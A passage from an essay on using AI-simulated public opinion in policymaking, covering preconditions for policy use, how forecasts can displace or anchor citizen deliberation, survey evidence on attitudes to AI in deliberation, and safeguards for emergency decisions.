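Flechtner also offers a test for telling the two roles apart. If users try to argue with a model or convince it about a contested question, they are treating it as an agent. The test can err in both directions. A citizen might argue with a model only to practise for the assembly, without caring what it concludes. A civil servant might never argue with the model but copy "64% support" from its output into a briefing for ministers. The test would miss him, although he gives the forecast far more authority than the citizen does. A better test is probably what people do with the output, and whether anyone can still reach a different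 conclusion.

### Conditions for letting a simulation into policy

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, are concerned with accurate simulations as well as inaccurate ones. A model of how immigrants respond to government policy could help a ministry design better housing support, or it could help the ministry find the most effective way to keep immigrants out. They propose three preconditions:

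- **Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings.** Such a simulation should have no significant role in policy unless its developers have worked with the group to calibrate it, checked it against what members report about their own lives, and stated what it cannot capture.
- **Developers should not simulate people without their participation.** The people concerned should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model. They should also see the results in plain language and be able to contest the interpretation before it informs a recommendation.
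- **Nobody should use a simulation without accountability.** The official record should name who commissioned it, chose the scenarios and validated it. Whoever commissioned it should not control the validation, and people whom the policy affects need a formal way to challenge it.

Luo and colleagues argue that simulations can turn political questions, such as who should bear the cost of a policy, into technical ones. Legislators who can't examine a model's assumptions have to defer to those who can, so the simulation replaces the legislators' judgement. They also warn that officials may accept a simulation as provisional and put it in the policy record, where their successors may treat it as an established baseline and calibrate new models against it.

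These conditions would make it much harder to pass off a forecast as the public's decision, but they have drawbacks. Luo and colleagues count any difference between a simulation and a community's own reports as a failure of the model. But communities disagree internally, so a model might contradict a community's most prominent members and agree with others. The second condition, that governments design each simulation with the people being simulated, would also remove much of the speed that made simulation attractive, unless they do this work before an emergency, as the New Zealand official did with her prompts. The paper does not test whether its proposed standards work.

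### How advice takes over

Advice becomes substitution most simply when officials quote the forecast as what the public thinks. The closest known example comes from journalism. New Statesman (2026) reports that in March an Axios article cited a finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, a company that questions AI-generated personas instead of people, and the article did not at first say so. There seems to be no recorded case involving a government, although outsiders would struggle to spot an unlabelled simulated figure in a ministerial briefing.

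A simulation can also narrow people's choices before they see them. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) quotes, as a benefit of simulations, that they let policymakers drop policies from the agenda when these "do not obtain the expected results". An assembly might then deliberate freely over four options without knowing that five others had been dropped. Similarly, participants in the Habermas Machine experiments chose only among drafts that had survived a simulated vote. Publishing the discarded options and letting the assembly bring them back would remove most of this problem.

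Simulations could also displace real deliberation because they cost less. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government*, a trade press article, warns that synthetic consultation may gradually crowd out slower and messier forms of engagement. This is a prediction, and there appear to be no figures on whether governments that use simulations hold fewer assemblies. Neighbouring fields face a similar temptation. Polling has become far more expensive because fewer people answer surveys, and the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026) describes researchers exploring synthetic respondents to fill the gap. *Fake Plastic Voters*, by Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, considers when political parties can use simulated focus groups, which take a fraction of the time and cost of real ones.

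A government that replaces an assembly with a simulation loses a source of information, as a party does when it replaces a focus group, but it also takes away a chance for citizens to take part. Rountree and Gastil acknowledge that simulations may lack the civic benefits of real deliberation. They compare these simulations to simulated juries, which could give people part of the experience of jury service now that plea bargaining and mediation have made jury trials rarer. The comparison can also serve as a warning, because cheaper procedures took over cases that juries might otherwise have heard. To keep simulations from displacing assemblies in the same way, a government could pay for them from a separate budget and publish how many assemblies it holds each year.

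Finally, a forecast may influence the people it is meant to inform. People tend to stay close to the first figure they hear, an effect called anchoring. If the 150 citizens read on the first morning that they are predicted to vote 96 to 54, some may treat that as the sensible result. Researchers do not appear to have tested this by showing a simulated verdict to some assemblies and withholding it from others.

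Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *AI and Collective Decisions*. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some participants then saw a display of a language model's predictions of how strongly other people supported each proposal, based on interviews with those people. Participants could also read about the interviewees' lives and hear recordings of them. The researchers chose which interviewees to display so that their average predicted support went against the participant's vote. Seeing the display had no clear effect on participants' support for the proposals.

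This is mildly reassuring about anchoring, but participants had voted before they saw the predictions, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the predictions from that of the voices. A direct test could randomly assign small groups to see no forecast, the real forecast, or one that researchers had shifted by 20 points. Until someone runs it, organisers could take some easy precautions by having members write down their own opinions first, work from a list of arguments without a tally, and see the forecast only after they have voted. The list can still steer a discussion by omitting arguments, so members should add their own before they read it.

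### What people think of AI in deliberation

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch ran the German survey mentioned earlier. In February 2025 they showed 1,850 adults descriptions of tasks such as selecting participants, summarising arguments and checking facts. Each person saw six of 12 possible tasks, three of which the description assigned at random to AI and three to humans. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, report how many people answered above the middle of the scale:

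| | Humans perform the task | AI performs the task |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expect good deliberation | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Of the 761 people who said at least once that they weren't interested in taking part with AI, 45% cited distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. The gap was smaller for people who thought AI benefits society and larger for those who worried about its risks. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference.

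The average differences were only about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. But the survey was about AI helping people deliberate, and most people would presumably consider AI deliberating in their place a bigger step. One of the 12 tasks involved AI agents acting out opposing perspectives, but the overall figures combine it with the other 11.

Results from other surveys are mixed. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which only 26% of US voters had positive views of AI. In an international survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. It also reports a strong preference for AI that helps people make their own informed choices, which is close to the advisory view. These results are compatible with the German ones, because someone can distrust a machine that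 summarises her neighbours' arguments and still think it would make better decisions than her member of parliament.

None of this shows whether a decision is legitimate, meaning that it has a rightful claim on people who disagree with it. People's acceptance can depend on whether a procedure looks fair and whether they won, so they may accept a rigged procedure or reject a fair one. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, no majority had decided anything, and the researchers arranged for every participant to see a decision go against them. Even so, among people who had not given an interview, those who saw the display trusted the outcome considerably more, by 0.71 standard deviations, than those who saw only the result. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, but was reassured by hearing their own recording among the others, which were also genuine.

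Among participants who had given a 45-minute interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested, so losing upset them more. If they are right, a government that cared only about acceptance would have reason to involve people less and show them a better display. Acceptance still matters, because a quarantine fails if people ignore it. But people may accept a procedure because they believe something that isn't true.

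### When the decision comes before the assembly

Suppose a dangerous virus is spreading abroad, and ministers have ten days to decide whether to stop citizens from flying home. An assembly would take three months to arrange. Ministers have at least three options.

| | Who decides now | What the public contributes | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the assembly | Nobody, so flights continue | A full deliberation, after three months | The virus arrives first |
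| Use ordinary discretion | Ministers, on the usual advice | Whatever ministers hear from the people they think of asking | Ministers overlook someone |
| Use a simulation provisionally | Ministers, on the usual advice and a published simulation | Comments within days, then a review by the assembly | Ministers treat the forecast as the public's answer, or the review never happens |

Waiting is the hardest option to defend here because it favours the people who want flights to continue. It makes more sense when little will change in the meantime, as with most decisions about whether to build a reactor.

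The comparison with ministers' ordinary discretion is closer. Ministers already have legal authority to act in an emergency, and voters know whom to blame. A simulation adds nothing to that authority, but it may remind ministers of people they had forgotten, such as seasonal workers who would be stranded abroad without money. An official can then phone some of these workers. The predicted vote is much less useful, since all six models in the Korean nuclear test ended with the wrong majority. Ministers could also use a predicted vote to shift the blame to the public.

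How much a simulation helps probably depends on the question. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning, found simulations more promising where officials can observe current conditions and adjust practical matters such as staffing, routes and communications. On that basis, a simulation might help officials word the quarantine instructions or predict where queues will form at the airport, but it would help less in deciding whether protecting people at home justifies abandoning people abroad.

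Ten days is also enough time to hear from some actual people. A round with the Habermas Machine takes a small group about 15 minutes, so a government that had already recruited a panel could collect several hundred citizens' opinions and criticisms in a day. This would be much less thorough than six weekends of study, but the objections would come from real people. The case for using a simulation is stronger when the deadline is only hours away or no such panel exists.

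If ministers use a simulation, they should give their own reasons for the decision and publish the simulation alongside them. Rountree and Gastil want users to disclose the software, the training data, the prompts, how the results influenced the decision, and how many times they ran the simulation. Disclosing the number of runs would make it harder for ministers to publish only a favourable one.

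The flight ban should then lapse on a fixed date, say after four months, unless parliament renews it after hearing from the assembly. Supporters would then have to make their case to people who can say no, whereas without the date opponents would have to win a majority to end a ban that citizens never debated. The date also makes it harder for a provisional forecast to become the permanent baseline that Luo and colleagues fear. Ministers should fund the assembly when they announce the ban, since a promise to consult people later is easy to drop once the emergency has passed.

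An expiry date helps only if the decision is reversible. Flights can resume, but someone who couldn't get home to a dying parent has lost that chance. A government that demolishes a neighbourhood based on a forecast can't restore it after a review. The more permanent the harm, the stronger the case for waiting or for acting on something better than a simulation.

Ministers also shouldn't be the only judges of what is urgent. Rountree and Gastil note that politicians sometimes manufacture crises to avoid deliberation, and a quick simulation would make this easier by letting them claim to have consulted the public. Parliament or a court could require ministers to show why no assembly, or even a one-day panel, could meet in time. No government appears to have tried such rules, so there is no evidence yet on how they would work. But if ministers use a new simulation to justify extending the ban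 after the four months, they can no longer say that there was no time to consult the public.
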